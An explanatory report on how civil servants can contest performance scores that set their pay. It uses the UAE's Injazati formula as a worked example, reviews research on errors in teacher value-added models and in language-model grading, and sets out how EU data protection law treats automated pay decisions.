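# Contesting AI performance scores that set civil servants' pay

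## How does a performance score become a civil servant's pay?

Civil servants' pay has traditionally depended on grade and length of service. Performance-related pay adds a raise or bonus based on a rating of the employee, the team or the office. Governments are tying more pay to such ratings, and some now track or produce them with software they describe as artificial intelligence (AI). An official whose rating is wrongly low loses money and may struggle to find out why. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the basis for a decision, dispute it with someone who can change it, and get it corrected. The use of AI to score civil servants for pay is recent and poorly documented, so most evidence on contesting a machine's score comes from teachers, platform workers, benefit claimants and exam candidates.

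The process that links work to pay is much the same with or without AI. In an appraisal, usually held once a year, a manager compares an employee's work with targets the two agreed earlier, or with a list of expected behaviours, and records a judgement, often as a number. The number places the employee in one of a few rating bands, each with its own consequence for pay. An official one point below a boundary can miss a bonus that a colleague one point above it receives, while two officials fifteen points apart within the same band may see no difference in pay.

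A manager's first rating often changes, because bonus budgets are limited and managers who work beside the same people all year have reasons to be generous. Some employers use forced distribution, which sets a cap or quota on the share of staff who may receive each rating. Senior managers then compare teams and adjust ratings, often to fit the quota, in a review called calibration.

Software can play three roles in this process, and the word "AI" in an announcement does not show which one is meant. It may calculate a score by applying a fixed formula to figures that people typed in. It may recommend a rating, for instance by running a language model over an official's case files and leaving a manager to accept or change the output. Or it may decide the rating and send it to payroll without anyone reviewing it. Only recommending and deciding can amount to AI scoring, meaning that a statistical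 model, a machine-learning system or a language model rates a person's work. An official who disputes a calculated score needs the inputs and the formula, and can then redo the calculation. An official who disputes a recommended rating also needs to know what information affected the model's output and whether the manager gave the rating any independent thought.

### The formula in the UAE's federal government

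The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has published enough about Injazati, its federal performance system, for an outsider to trace a score from the first entry to the bonus. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (161) of 2025* (2025) put the system into force on 1 January 2026 for federal staff from grade 7 to undersecretary. Lower grades, mostly support staff, have a separate evaluation based on their assigned tasks. The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) provides the platform.

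FAHR's *Performance Management System “Injazati” Procedures Guide for Federal Government Employees* (2026) sets out the steps. Between January and March, employee and manager agree on three to five objectives, each with a weight of 10% to 40% and two to five measurable indicators. They hold at least one documented review during the year. In November and December, the employee reports a result for every indicator. The manager then checks the results and rates a set of behavioural competencies, such as collaboration and readiness for change. The manager scores each competency as 100% for "proficient", 85% for "partially proficient" or 65% for "not proficient".

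The system divides each result by its target, averages these ratios within each objective, multiplies each average by the objective's weight and adds up the results. It then combines this objectives score with the average competency score. The objectives score counts for 80% of the total for leaders, 70% for supervisors, experts and grades 1 to 3, and 60% for grades 4 to 7, and the competency score makes up the rest.

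One of the guide's two worked examples is the head of an employee relations department, whose objectives look like this:

| Objective and weight | Indicator | Target | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff planning, 40% | Days to fill a vacancy | 30 | 28 | 107% |
| | Recruitment efficiency | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| | Retention of new staff | 90% | 100% | 111% |
| Work environment, 30% | Gain in employee satisfaction | 5% | 8% | 160% |
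| | Days to process a request | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Support for decisions, 30% | Data accuracy | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| | Compliance with internal rules | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| | Gain in HR maturity score | 10% | 12% | 120% |

The three objectives average 106%, 130% and 101%, and their weighted sum is 112%. The manager rates three competencies at 100% and three at 85%, for an average of 93%. The total is 0.7 × 112 + 0.3 × 93 = 78.4 + 27.9 = 106.3%, which falls in Level 4, "Exceeds Expectations".

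Competency scores cannot exceed 100%, so staff can reach the top two bands only by exceeding their targets. Even with a perfect competency score, the head of employee relations would need an objectives score of about 136% to pass the 125% line for Level 5, and an official in grades 4 to 7 would need about 142%. The formula has no visible cap on the score for a single indicator (satisfaction scored 160%), which gives staff a reason to argue for modest targets.

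The bands, the quotas and the bonus ceilings fit together as follows, according to the official text in the UAE Cabinet's *Annexes to Cabinet Resolution No. (161) of 2025* (2025):

| Level | Total score | Permitted share of staff | Annual bonus, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Exceptional | more than 125% | 0–5% | 2 total salaries |
| 4, Exceeds Expectations | 101–125% | 0–15% | 1.5 total salaries |
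| 3, Meets Expectations | 81–100% | 60–80% | 1 total salary |
| 2, Below Expectations | 65–80% | 0–15% | none |
| 1, Unacceptable | less than 65% | 0–5% | none |

The guide writes "gross salary" where the annexes write "total salary", and neither bonus table gives the period that salary covers. It is almost certainly a month. The UAE Government's *Federal Law by Decree No. (49) of 2022* (2022) defines gross salary as basic salary plus approved bonuses and allowances. It refers general staff to the scales in the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution #(23) for the Year 2012* (2012), which state pay per month. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2024* (2024) also limits each person's combined rewards to 100,000 dirhams (AED) a year. The lowest salary on the general 2012 scales for any grade within Injazati is AED 7,330 a month. If the tables meant annual salary, the Level 4 ceiling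 of one and a half salaries would be at least about AED 132,000, so nobody on those scales could reach it.

The head of employee relations can therefore receive up to one and a half months' pay. The bonus depends on the entity's budget, and under the rules a reward is not an acquired right of the employee.

### One wrong entry

Suppose someone wrongly records the 8% gain in employee satisfaction as 5%. The indicator drops from 160% to 100%. It is one of two equally weighted indicators in an objective that makes up 30% of a component, and that component makes up 70% of the total. The indicator's share of the total is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 10.5%, so the 60-point drop lowers the total by 6.3 points.

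The new total is 99.7% with every decimal carried, 99.5% using the guide's rounded subtotals, and 100.0% if 6.3 is subtracted from the published 106.3. All three fall in Level 3, where the ceiling is one month's pay. On the 2012 scale an unmarried Emirati in grade 1 earns AED 26,655 a month, so the ceiling would fall by about AED 13,300. The error would also make the official ineligible for promotion to a higher grade and cut the largest ordinary salary increase from 7% of basic pay to 5%. The 2024 bonus rules bar staff from taking an annual bonus and a promotion in the same year, so the official could not have had both even without the error.

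This is a calculation error because the score differs from what the system's own rules would give with correct data. It is also among the easiest errors to contest, since anyone can show it with the table above and a calculator. A recorded gain of 6% would have kept the official in Level 4, at 101.8%. By comparison, a manager who lowered one competency from "proficient" to "partially proficient" would change the total by only 0.75 points.

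One band runs from 81% to 100% and the next from 101% to 125%, so a score of 100.5% falls in neither. Such scores have to be rounded, but the guide's two examples round differently. The assistant undersecretary's objectives total of 92.1% is the sum of rounded parts, whereas the guide gives the head of employee relations 112% even though the rounded parts add up to 111.3%.

A score can also be wrong if an indicator's direction is set incorrectly. Filling vacancies in 28 days against a target of 30 is a good result, but dividing 28 by 30 gives 93%, not 107%. FAHR's *User Manual for Self-Service of the Federal Government Performance Management System “Injazati”* (2026) tells employees to mark each indicator as "Increasing Better" or "Decreasing Better". The wrong mark on the vacancy indicator would lower the official's score by about 1.3 points.

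FAHR's English copy of the resolution misprints the competency weight for supervisors as 20%, while the official annexes and the guide give 30%. Anyone who checked the example using the misprinted weight would get 97.0% and conclude that Level 3 was right.

### Quotas, calibration and grievances

Even a correct score of 106.3% does not guarantee Level 4, because the quotas in the table are mandatory. The head of an entity may raise the limits for Levels 4 and 5 by up to five percentage points each. If 50 of a ministry's 200 staff score between 101% and 125%, it may place 30 of them in Level 4, or 40 with the full extra allowance, so at least ten must drop to Level 3 however well they did. Level 3 must hold between 60% and 80% of staff, Level 2 at most 15% and Level 1 at most 5%. Levels 1 and 2 have no minimum, but because Level 3 may hold no more than 80%, under the ordinary limits they can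 stay empty only if Levels 4 and 5 are both full.

Like the quotas, the cut-offs are a policy choice. FAHR's training slides, *The Federal Government Employee Performance Management System “Injazati”* (2026), show that the previous system rated anything above 100% as "Exceptional", so the same 106.3% would have reached the top band. The slides also list staff dissatisfaction with mandatory quotas among the old system's problems. Injazati keeps the quotas and adds the extra allowance.

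Two to four levels of managers review the ratings, starting with the section head or department director. The results then go to a Calibration Committee of the entity's most senior officials, led by the undersecretary or director-general. The committee must check compliance with the quotas and review at least everyone in Levels 1 and 5. It can change a score that does not match the evidence of the employee's achievements. The guide gives no method for choosing who moves down when a band exceeds its quota. Employees see their final rating only after the committee has approved it.

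This makes a grievance harder to argue than it would be if the result depended on arithmetic alone. If an official expected Level 4 and receives notice of Level 3, the cause may be a wrong entry, the committee's reading of the evidence or a full quota, and each calls for a different argument. The guide provides for notice of the result but doesn't mention a statement of reasons.

Any employee may file a grievance with their own entity's Grievance Committee within five working days of the notice. Staff rated Level 1 may then appeal to a Federal Government Appeals Committee within ten working days, and its decision is final. For everyone else, the internal route ends with a committee inside the organisation that set the rating. The restriction makes some sense, because a Level 1 rating starts a process of written warnings that can end in dismissal. But errors that move people between Levels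 3 and 4 also affect pay, and most staff are in the middle of the distribution. Later correction is possible only in exceptional cases, because an entity may not amend approved results without referring the matter to FAHR.

How often staff will use these rights is unknown. The 2024 pilot covered 300 employees in four entities for four months. The first government-wide cycle reaches calibration between January and March 2027.

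### What the AI does

FAHR (2025) announced Injazati as an "AI-powered" system with AI-powered insights for personnel departments. In *UAE launches smart system for government employees*, a Gulf News report on the launch, Al Hammadi put AI "at the core" of the system. Al Hammadi reported that AI suggests performance targets suited to each employee's role and recommends training, and that the system continuously tracks "actual activities" and sends alerts on progress.

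None of the published rules provides for AI to rate employees. FAHR's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an automatic calculation for objectives and a manual rating by the line manager for competencies. It mentions AI as one source of suggested objectives, along with manual entry and a bank of existing objectives. In the user manual, likewise, employees may use AI to draft objectives and indicators at the start of the year, and they enter their own results at the end. If the manager edits a result, the rating changes automatically. On this evidence, Injazati calculates but does not recommend or decide, and it falls outside AI scoring as defined above.

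The AI can still affect pay through the targets it suggests. If the employee and manager had accepted a suggested target of 8% for the satisfaction gain instead of 5%, the true gain of 8% would have scored 100%. The total would still have been 99.7%, and the employee would have been placed in Level 3 with no mistake in any record. A grievance the following year would have little basis, because both had approved the target. The time to question a suggested target is during the planning phase, or at a later review when the rules still allow changes with the manager's approval.

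### Pay schemes in other governments

Governments tie pay to ratings far more often than they use AI to rate staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, has found that governments use AI in personnel management mostly for recruitment and training. The UAE's suggestions for training fit that pattern, and its suggestions for objectives go slightly beyond it.

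Forced distribution is spreading in the United States, where the government set a 40% cap on top ratings in September 2026. The UAE's cap is stricter, at 20% for Levels 4 and 5 together, or 30% with the extra allowance, but under either country's cap, work that meets the standard for a top rating may not receive one. US federal agencies can run their appraisals on USA Performance, software from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which describes it as a web-based tool for writing performance plans, tracking work, recording feedback and ratings, and signing off electronically. These functions automate paperwork, and OPM's description does not mention the software judging the work.

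The United Kingdom's May 2026 scheme for senior officials ties progression, or movement up through a grade's pay range, to performance. A wrong rating can therefore cost an official more than a single bonus, because a missed step lowers the salary from which later raises start.

Greece pays bonuses for meeting targets. Enikos' *Έξτρα μισθός για 40.000 δημοσίους υπαλλήλους* (2026), a Greek news report from August, says that the interior ministry is doubling the budget for the main target bonus from €20 million to €40 million, and that about 40,000 staff were to receive a bonus in the autumn. The scheme now considers a service's measurable results, not only whether it completed an action, and is gradually extending to municipalities and hospitals. According to the report's summary, it also uses AI to monitor the performance indicators.

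Published figures for the bonus are hard to reconcile. Enikos puts it at about 15% of annual earnings and also calls it one extra salary, though 15% of a year's pay is nearly two months' pay. Newsbomb's *Μπόνους για 40.000 δημόσιους υπαλλήλους* (2026) gives it as up to one extra salary. The main budget divided among 40,000 people would be only €1,000 each, but that count includes staff whose rewards come from other funds. In 2022 the scheme paid €20.99 million to 13,588 people, or about €1,545 each, which looks closer to one month's pay than two.

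Such a bonus is hard for an employee to dispute because the target applies to the whole office. A clerk in a tax office can check their own file, but to show that the office's indicator is wrong, they would need figures on the work of everyone else there. If software monitors the indicator, they would also need an explanation of how it processes those figures.

Greece also appraises officials individually, and AI's role there is closer to the rating itself. In *Πώς προέκυψαν οι 1.362 «άριστοι» του Δημοσίου;* (2026), published in November, WIRED Greece interviewed the deputy interior minister, Vivi Charalabogianni, about the final results of the 2023 appraisal, which named 1,362 employees as "excellent". The magazine describes AI's role as supportive, which could mean anything from checking forms for missing entries to proposing who deserved the top grade. An official who missed that grade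 would need to know which. The final results also came almost three years after the end of 2023, so evidence for a challenge may be hard to find.

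## What mistakes do scoring systems make, and who can see them?

An official can dispute a score only after noticing that something is wrong with it. The mistyped satisfaction figure in the UAE example was a calculation error, which anyone with the records and the formula can prove. A validity error is a correctly calculated score that does not reflect the quality of the person's work. Proving one requires evidence from outside the system, because recalculating the score gives the same number.

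| Mistake | Type | Can the person notice it? | Whom it hits | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Calculation | Yes, if they can see their own entries | Usually one person | The original records |
| Bug in the code | Calculation | Rarely, because the inputs look right | Often many people | An independent recalculation of everyone's scores |
| Work the data do not cover | Validity | Yes | People with unusual duties | A comparison of the person's actual work with the list of inputs |
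| Random noise | Validity | Not from a single score | Everyone, with most effect near band boundaries | Repeated measurement, or a published margin of error |
| Systematic bias against a group | Validity | Rarely, because they see only their own score | The whole group | Average scores of groups that do similar work |
| A measure that misses what matters | Validity | Often, but they can seldom prove it | Everyone under that measure | A separate measure of the result the office exists to produce |
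| Someone else's wrong score, where staff compete for places | Either | No | Whoever is close to the cut-off | Colleagues' records and the full ranking |

### Data, code and missing work

Staff are good at catching wrong inputs if the employer shows them the inputs as well as the total score. When Washington, D.C., scored its teachers, it let them confirm whether they had taught each pupil maths or reading, and for what part of the year (Isenberg and Walsh, 2014, *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year*).

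Checking the entries does not reveal a bug, because every entry can be right while the score is wrong, as when a coding error distorted some D.C. teachers' scores. An official can recalculate an Injazati score by hand, but nobody can do that for a model that uses the records of thousands of other people.

The Washington system also left some teaching out of its scores. It excluded pupils who had repeated or skipped a grade, pupils with missing or conflicting records, and pupils whom no eligible teacher had claimed. Teachers with fewer than 15 eligible pupils received no score. These rules had technical reasons (a pupil who repeats a grade has no test from the grade below in the previous year), but they meant that months of work with such pupils did not count towards a teacher's score. Similarly, an official gets no credit for training new colleagues or handling an emergency outside the agreed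 objectives. These teachers and officials know what is missing, but they need to find someone with the power to count it.

### Noise and value-added models

Random noise is variation in a score that has nothing to do with the person's work. The UAE's head of employee relations would keep Level 4 with a recorded satisfaction gain of 6% but lose it with 5%. If the gain were the difference between two annual surveys, each of 400 randomly chosen staff, chance alone could move it by up to about seven percentage points either way. Nobody could then tell from the surveys whether the true gain was 5 points or 8. The official would see nothing wrong, because every record would be correct.

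Researchers have closely studied noise in value-added models, which rate teachers by comparing pupils' test results with the results predicted for them. The Washington version used a statistical analysis to predict each pupil's score from their earlier scores in maths and reading, their family's poverty status, whether they changed school during the year, and the average level and spread of achievement in their class. If the model predicted an average of 50 points for a class and the class averaged 53, the teacher's value added would be 3 points. Pupils who spent only part of the year with a teacher counted for less. A final adjustment, called shrinkage, moved estimates based on little data towards the average.

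A class of twenty or thirty pupils is a small sample, and its average score changes for many reasons that a teacher cannot control. In *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains*, Schochet and Chiang (2010) estimated how often a typical system would misclassify upper elementary teachers. They modelled schemes that compare each teacher with the district average and use a statistical test to pick out high and low performers. With one year of data, the test would wrongly pick out about 35% of truly average teachers and miss a similar share of teachers who really differed from the average. With three years of data, both rates fell to about 25%. Overall error rates across all the teachers who could be misclassified were lower, between 10% and 20%. These figures come from formulas and simulations because nobody knows each teacher's true quality.

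The estimates are sixteen years old and concern one kind of model, so only the reasoning behind them, not the percentages, transfers to civil servants. Error falls as each score draws on more results, so an average over a thousand processed applications should be steadier than an average over one class. Schochet and Chiang also found less error in scores for whole schools, which supports office-wide bonuses like Greece's, although a single clerk can hardly check those. But an annual bonus normally rests on one year of data, for which the error rates were highest.

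### Bias and the wrong measure

Random errors in scores tend to even out over a career, but bias affects the same people every year. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, describes a test in which researchers ran a value-added model backwards and found that pupils' fifth-grade teachers were good predictors of the same pupils' fourth-grade scores. Teachers can't influence pupils before meeting them, so the model must have picked up something else, such as the way schools sort pupils into classes. A teacher who regularly gets harder classes would then regularly lose points, as would an official who always gets the most complicated files and is scored on files closed per week.

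Designers can correct for some of this when they have the data. Washington added class characteristics to its model in 2012–13. It also had to use pupils' poverty records from earlier years, because a growing number of schools no longer collected that information for each child. The person scored sees none of this and cannot tell from one low score whether the cause is bad luck, poor work or bias. Only the employer holds the data needed to compare groups.

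Staff are often the first to suspect that a measure misses what matters. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested for this problem in teaching, a public service with a measurable result. They had 16 language models read transcripts of primary school maths lessons from four US school districts and rate the teaching on seven tasks. They then compared the models' rankings with those of trained observers and with a value-added model's estimates of how much the teachers' pupils had learned.

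The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' did not track pupils' learning any better, and in many cases they tracked it worse. An employer that checked only for agreement with expert raters, the usual test, would have missed this problem. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so buying a different model would probably not have helped much. These findings warrant caution because value-added estimates are noisy, and the observers watched videos while the models had only text.

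Most government offices have nothing like pupils' test results to check scores against. A permit officer may be sure that a count of permits rewards haste and invites gaming, but to prove it they would need a record of which permits later caused trouble.

### When a colleague's error costs you money

Under a quota, a mistake in one official's record can lower another official's rating. In the UAE ministry with 200 staff, 50 score high enough for the 30 places in Level 4. Suppose the committee fills the places in order of score, and a wrong entry lifts one colleague from 99% into the top 30. The official who was thirtieth becomes thirty-first and drops to Level 3. A right to inspect one's own record would not help that official, whose own data are all correct. Correcting the mistake is also awkward, because it means taking a place from someone who may have done nothing wrong.

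Even without a quota, a statistical model can make one person's score depend on other people. A value-added score compares a teacher with other teachers, using predictions based on all their pupils. Isenberg and Walsh note that charter school organisations in Washington could choose whether to supply data for high school teachers, so a high school teacher's score depended partly on which other schools had joined. Houston's teachers challenged their value-added scores in court partly because they could not check them.

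### How well do language models grade?

A language model that rates documents can make most of these mistakes, and it has no formula that an official could recalculate. Evidence on such models comes mainly from student essays. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 65 studies that compared models' scores with human raters' scores. Many used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for much more than small ones. Reported values ran from 0.00 to 0.97, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. Of the 65 studies, 53 used essays in English, one used Arabic and none used Greek, which is a serious gap if the UAE or Greece wants a model to grade officials' writing.

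Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that agreement between AI and staff marks varied widely between universities. In March 2026 they had three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked for the students' degrees. They tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best prompt on the rest. The highest agreement with staff marks (kappa) was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

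Agreement on the band matters most for pay. AI models gave assignments the same degree class as the human marker 55% to 62% of the time at Cambridge, depending on the model, but only 34% to 37% at Manchester Metropolitan.

All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. When human markers scored two assignments ten points apart, the models scored them about three points apart. They marked first-class work almost 12 points too low on average and work below 50 almost 12 points too high. A performance-related pay scheme with this fault would underpay its best staff, who would see only a respectable score.

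None of the three models improved when told not to bunch its marks. Averaging their marks did not reliably beat the best single model, because the models often erred in the same direction. All three did so on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models agreed with one another most and with human markers least.

Rerunning the same model also reveals few mistakes. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, and the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model. An official who asks for a rerun of a wrong score will therefore usually get the same wrong answer, although with the least consistent model about 13% of assignments changed class by chance.

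The wording of the prompt affected some models more than others. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points across the 27 versions of the prompt. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini clearly worse. A published list of criteria may therefore be a poor guide to what determines the scores a model gives.

Style may be part of the explanation. Of 33 measurable features of the texts, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length, five were reliably related to the human marks and twenty to the combined machine marks. Earlier research that Corsi and colleagues review also found that scores can vary with a writer's gender, race or first language when a model can infer these from the text. *Style over Substance* (2026) warns that agreement with human reviewers, the usual reassurance about machine scores, does not rule out a systematic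 bias about language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed such agreement on 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, where its scores were closer to the average human reviewer's than another human reviewer's were.

Models may also give higher scores to text written by models. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that, compared with human raters, a language model gave higher ratings to feedback written by a language model and lower ratings to feedback from human teaching assistants. If this holds for office work, an official who drafts reports unaided could score below a colleague who has a chatbot write them.

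Scoring models can also miss a minority view when the rules leave room for judgement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that three trained examiners and 26 language models gave the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners and models agreed where the marking rules settled the matter. For one question, the rules did not say how to treat a correct conclusion that left out the decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading. The sample was small, and the view the models missed was the harsh one. But if only a minority of experts would value an official's unusual work, the employer might run many models and find none that scored it highly.

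### The managers they would replace

These results look less bad beside human appraisal, because supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found a correlation of .65 between two supervisors' ratings, where 1 would mean they ranked everyone identically. The correlation was .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for other jobs. Older research cited in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* had put the correlation at about .52.

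Even with a correlation of .65 between two managers' ratings, an official's rating depends a lot on luck. The UAE's ordinary limits allow a fifth of staff in the top two levels. If two managers each picked the best fifth of the same staff, and their ratings followed a bell curve, they would agree on only about 53% of their choices. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because two supervisors can see different parts of a person's work, but the official's bonus still depends on whose view counts.

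On some scoring tasks, language models do as well as people or better. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared several models with human raters on 744 pieces of knowledge work and used a separate panel of experts as the standard. The best models' ratings correlated with the experts' at up to .62, against .50 for the combined ratings of the ordinary human raters. The models were also more consistent. Older models showed the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression affects every other rating, while newer ones barely did. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts score conversations for conflict resolution and project management. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, even after several rounds of training, and a model agreed with them about as well.

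Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer (2024) found in *Taking It Easy* that purpose-built text models scored appraisal comments more reliably than human coders did, using datasets from six organisations. But if a manager's comment is unfair, a score based on it will be unfair too, even if the model reads the comment reliably.

The most direct test of ratings that set pay is in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026). The paper reuses an experiment in which crowd workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, and raters estimated each worker's overall result from one page out of ten. Human raters gave about 9.7 points more out of 100 when they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini, given the same information, did not change its ratings. Its estimates were also closer than the human raters' to the workers' true results, by about 9 points without a bonus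 and nearly 13 with one.

That is a real advantage, but the task was unusually easy to score. The raters knew how workers in general had performed and saw an objective count for each one. The benchmark the model matched so closely was a straight line fitted to the data, so an employer with such counts could use a simple formula that staff can check. When Rilke and Sliwka asked the same model to judge the chief executives of large US companies without such counts, it rated them much like a human manager would. It gave 61% of them the middle grade, and when told to place the worst fifth in the bottom category, it put 0.2% there. It came close to the requested shares with job applications, but only when it rated them in groups of five, and then each applicant's grade could depend on the other four.

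Models and managers may thus be wrong about equally often on written work, but their errors affect staff differently. A harsh manager affects one team, and an official who moves to another team is assessed by someone else. A model's bias affects the official in every office that uses the model, and each new low score seems to confirm the last. Because the bias is uniform, it is easier to find for anyone who can see everyone's scores, which in practice usually means the employer.

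## When does EU data protection law treat a score as an automated decision?

Noticing a mistake in a score helps an official only if someone has to explain the score and can change it. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require both for automated decisions, which it defines as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An official whose pay score meets that definition can demand more from the employer than one whose score narrowly misses it.

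The GDPR applies to public bodies as well as companies, so a Greek ministry has to follow it. The UAE's federal government does not have to, and Injazati appears below only as a worked example. An almost identical rule in a separate regulation covers the EU's own officials.

Any automated processing of personal data counts, whether it uses AI or a simple formula. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of an automated decision in which a factory worker's pay for each shift is calculated from automatically recorded productivity data.

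### A prohibition with three exceptions

In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU read Article 22's right "not to be subject to" an automated decision as a prohibition. An employer can therefore breach the article even if nobody objects. The Court's interpretation binds national courts.

Pay decisions should usually have effects serious enough to count. If a statute gives an official a raise for a certain rating, the rating has a legal effect. A discretionary bonus has to qualify as "similarly significant", but the bar does not seem high. One of the Court's leading cases on automated decisions concerned a refused phone contract worth €10 a month, far less than Greece's target bonus. A score that moves an official from 105% to 110% within the same rating band may not affect pay and so may fall outside the article.

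Three exceptions lift the prohibition, and the safeguards differ between them:

| Exception | When it applies | Safeguards | Difficulty for a pay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | The employer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | A manager could rate the employee instead |
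| Authorisation by law | EU or national law authorises the decision | The authorising law must itself lay down suitable safeguards | Someone has to pass such a law |
| Explicit consent | The person has expressly agreed | The same as for a contract | Staff can seldom refuse their employer freely |

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are necessary for the contract. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018, a decision is not necessary if the employer could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method. Necessity is hard to show here because managers have rated staff for as long as performance-related pay has existed. An employer might argue that human rating is slower or less consistent, but that would make automation useful rather than necessary.

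Consent is also a weak justification for automated pay decisions. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, such as between a person and a public authority. For civil servants, the public authority is also the employer, which adds a second imbalance.

Even where an exception in Article 22 allows an automated decision, the decision may not rest on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. This rule would apply to a scoring model that counted sick days against an official.

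### Officials without an employment contract

Many civil servants have no employment contract. A German career official, or *Beamter*, holds office by appointment, and statutes set the pay. Permanent officials in Greece are also appointed. For these officials the contract exception is a poor fit and consent is a doubtful legal basis, so a government that wants software to decide their pay needs a law that authorises it.

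Article 22 lists its minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent. For decisions that a law authorises, it requires "suitable measures" and leaves the details to the legislature. Read literally, this would guarantee a clerk on a contract the right to human intervention, while an appointed official would have whatever safeguards the legislature chose to provide.

The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap. The Court said that an authorising law must include at least the same rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The employer must also use appropriate statistical procedures, reduce the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. If a law lacks these safeguards, the exception should not apply and the prohibition remains. The Court made these remarks about German credit-scoring rules and has not applied them to a civil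 service statute.

National laws differ in how much automation they allow. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative act only where another rule allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A performance bonus normally involves discretion, so this rule would prevent a German authority from leaving the award entirely to software. The rule does not cover the appraisal behind the bonus, because German law does not treat an appraisal as an administrative act.

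France allows fully automated administrative decisions more broadly. But its Constitutional Council held in 2018 that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may not be the only basis for an individual decision. French law also bars an authority from deciding an administrative appeal by software alone. A fixed formula like Injazati's could satisfy the 2018 ruling, but a model that kept retraining itself on new appraisals could not.

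The GDPR also lets member states add rules for the workplace. Under Article 88, laws and collective agreements may set "more specific rules" on employees' data if they include suitable and specific measures to protect staff, particularly on transparency and monitoring. In March 2023, in case C-34/21, the Court decided how this provision affects public employees. During the pandemic, the education ministry of the German state of Hesse arranged to live-stream school lessons. It asked pupils or their parents for consent, but not the teachers. The ministry believed it could rely on a state law that allowed the use of employees' data where the employment relationship made it necessary. The teachers' staff council took the ministry to court.

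The Court held that Article 88 covers public staff as well as private employees, since both work under someone else's direction for pay. It also held that a national rule is not "more specific" if it only repeats the GDPR's general conditions. National courts must disregard such a rule unless it can serve as a legal basis under the GDPR's ordinary provisions on legal duties and public tasks. In case C-65/23, decided in December 2024, the Court added that collective agreements under Article 88 must also meet the GDPR's other requirements, and that courts may review them in full.

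Both cases limit what a government can rely on, though neither involved scoring. A clause that lets ministries process staff data "where necessary for employment" would be a weak basis for automated pay decisions, because it doesn't mention them or protect anyone from them. A deal with the unions could not waive the safeguards.

### A manager who signs off the rating

Most governments that use software to rate civil servants will probably have a manager approve the recommended rating before it affects pay. The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for the employer to argue that the manager made the decision.

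SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders took the decisions. In December 2023 the Court rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

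The Court reasoned that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so in practice the score decided the outcome. It added that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Suppose a ministry's software proposes a rating for each official and a line manager confirms it. The Court's factual reason applies well if managers nearly always accept the proposed rating. Its legal reason applies less well, because the ministry both runs the software and makes the decision, so it cannot claim that another organisation holds the method. The gap that worried the Court would return if the ministry bought the software from a supplier that keeps the method secret. An employer could argue that the ruling is limited to credit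 agencies and contracts, since the Court's formal answer covers only those. But the Court was interpreting the general word "decision", and its reasoning does not depend on the person being a borrower.

To show that managers draw strongly on the software, an official would need to know how often they change its proposals. If a ministry's software recommends 40 of its 200 staff for the top ratings, two managers who each picked 40 names independently would agree on only about half of them, given how often supervisors' ratings differ. They would therefore classify about 81% of the staff the same way. A manager who changes only four of the software's 200 classifications agrees with 98% of them. That does not prove that the manager deferred to the software, because both may have used the same records, but the employer should be able to explain the high agreement.

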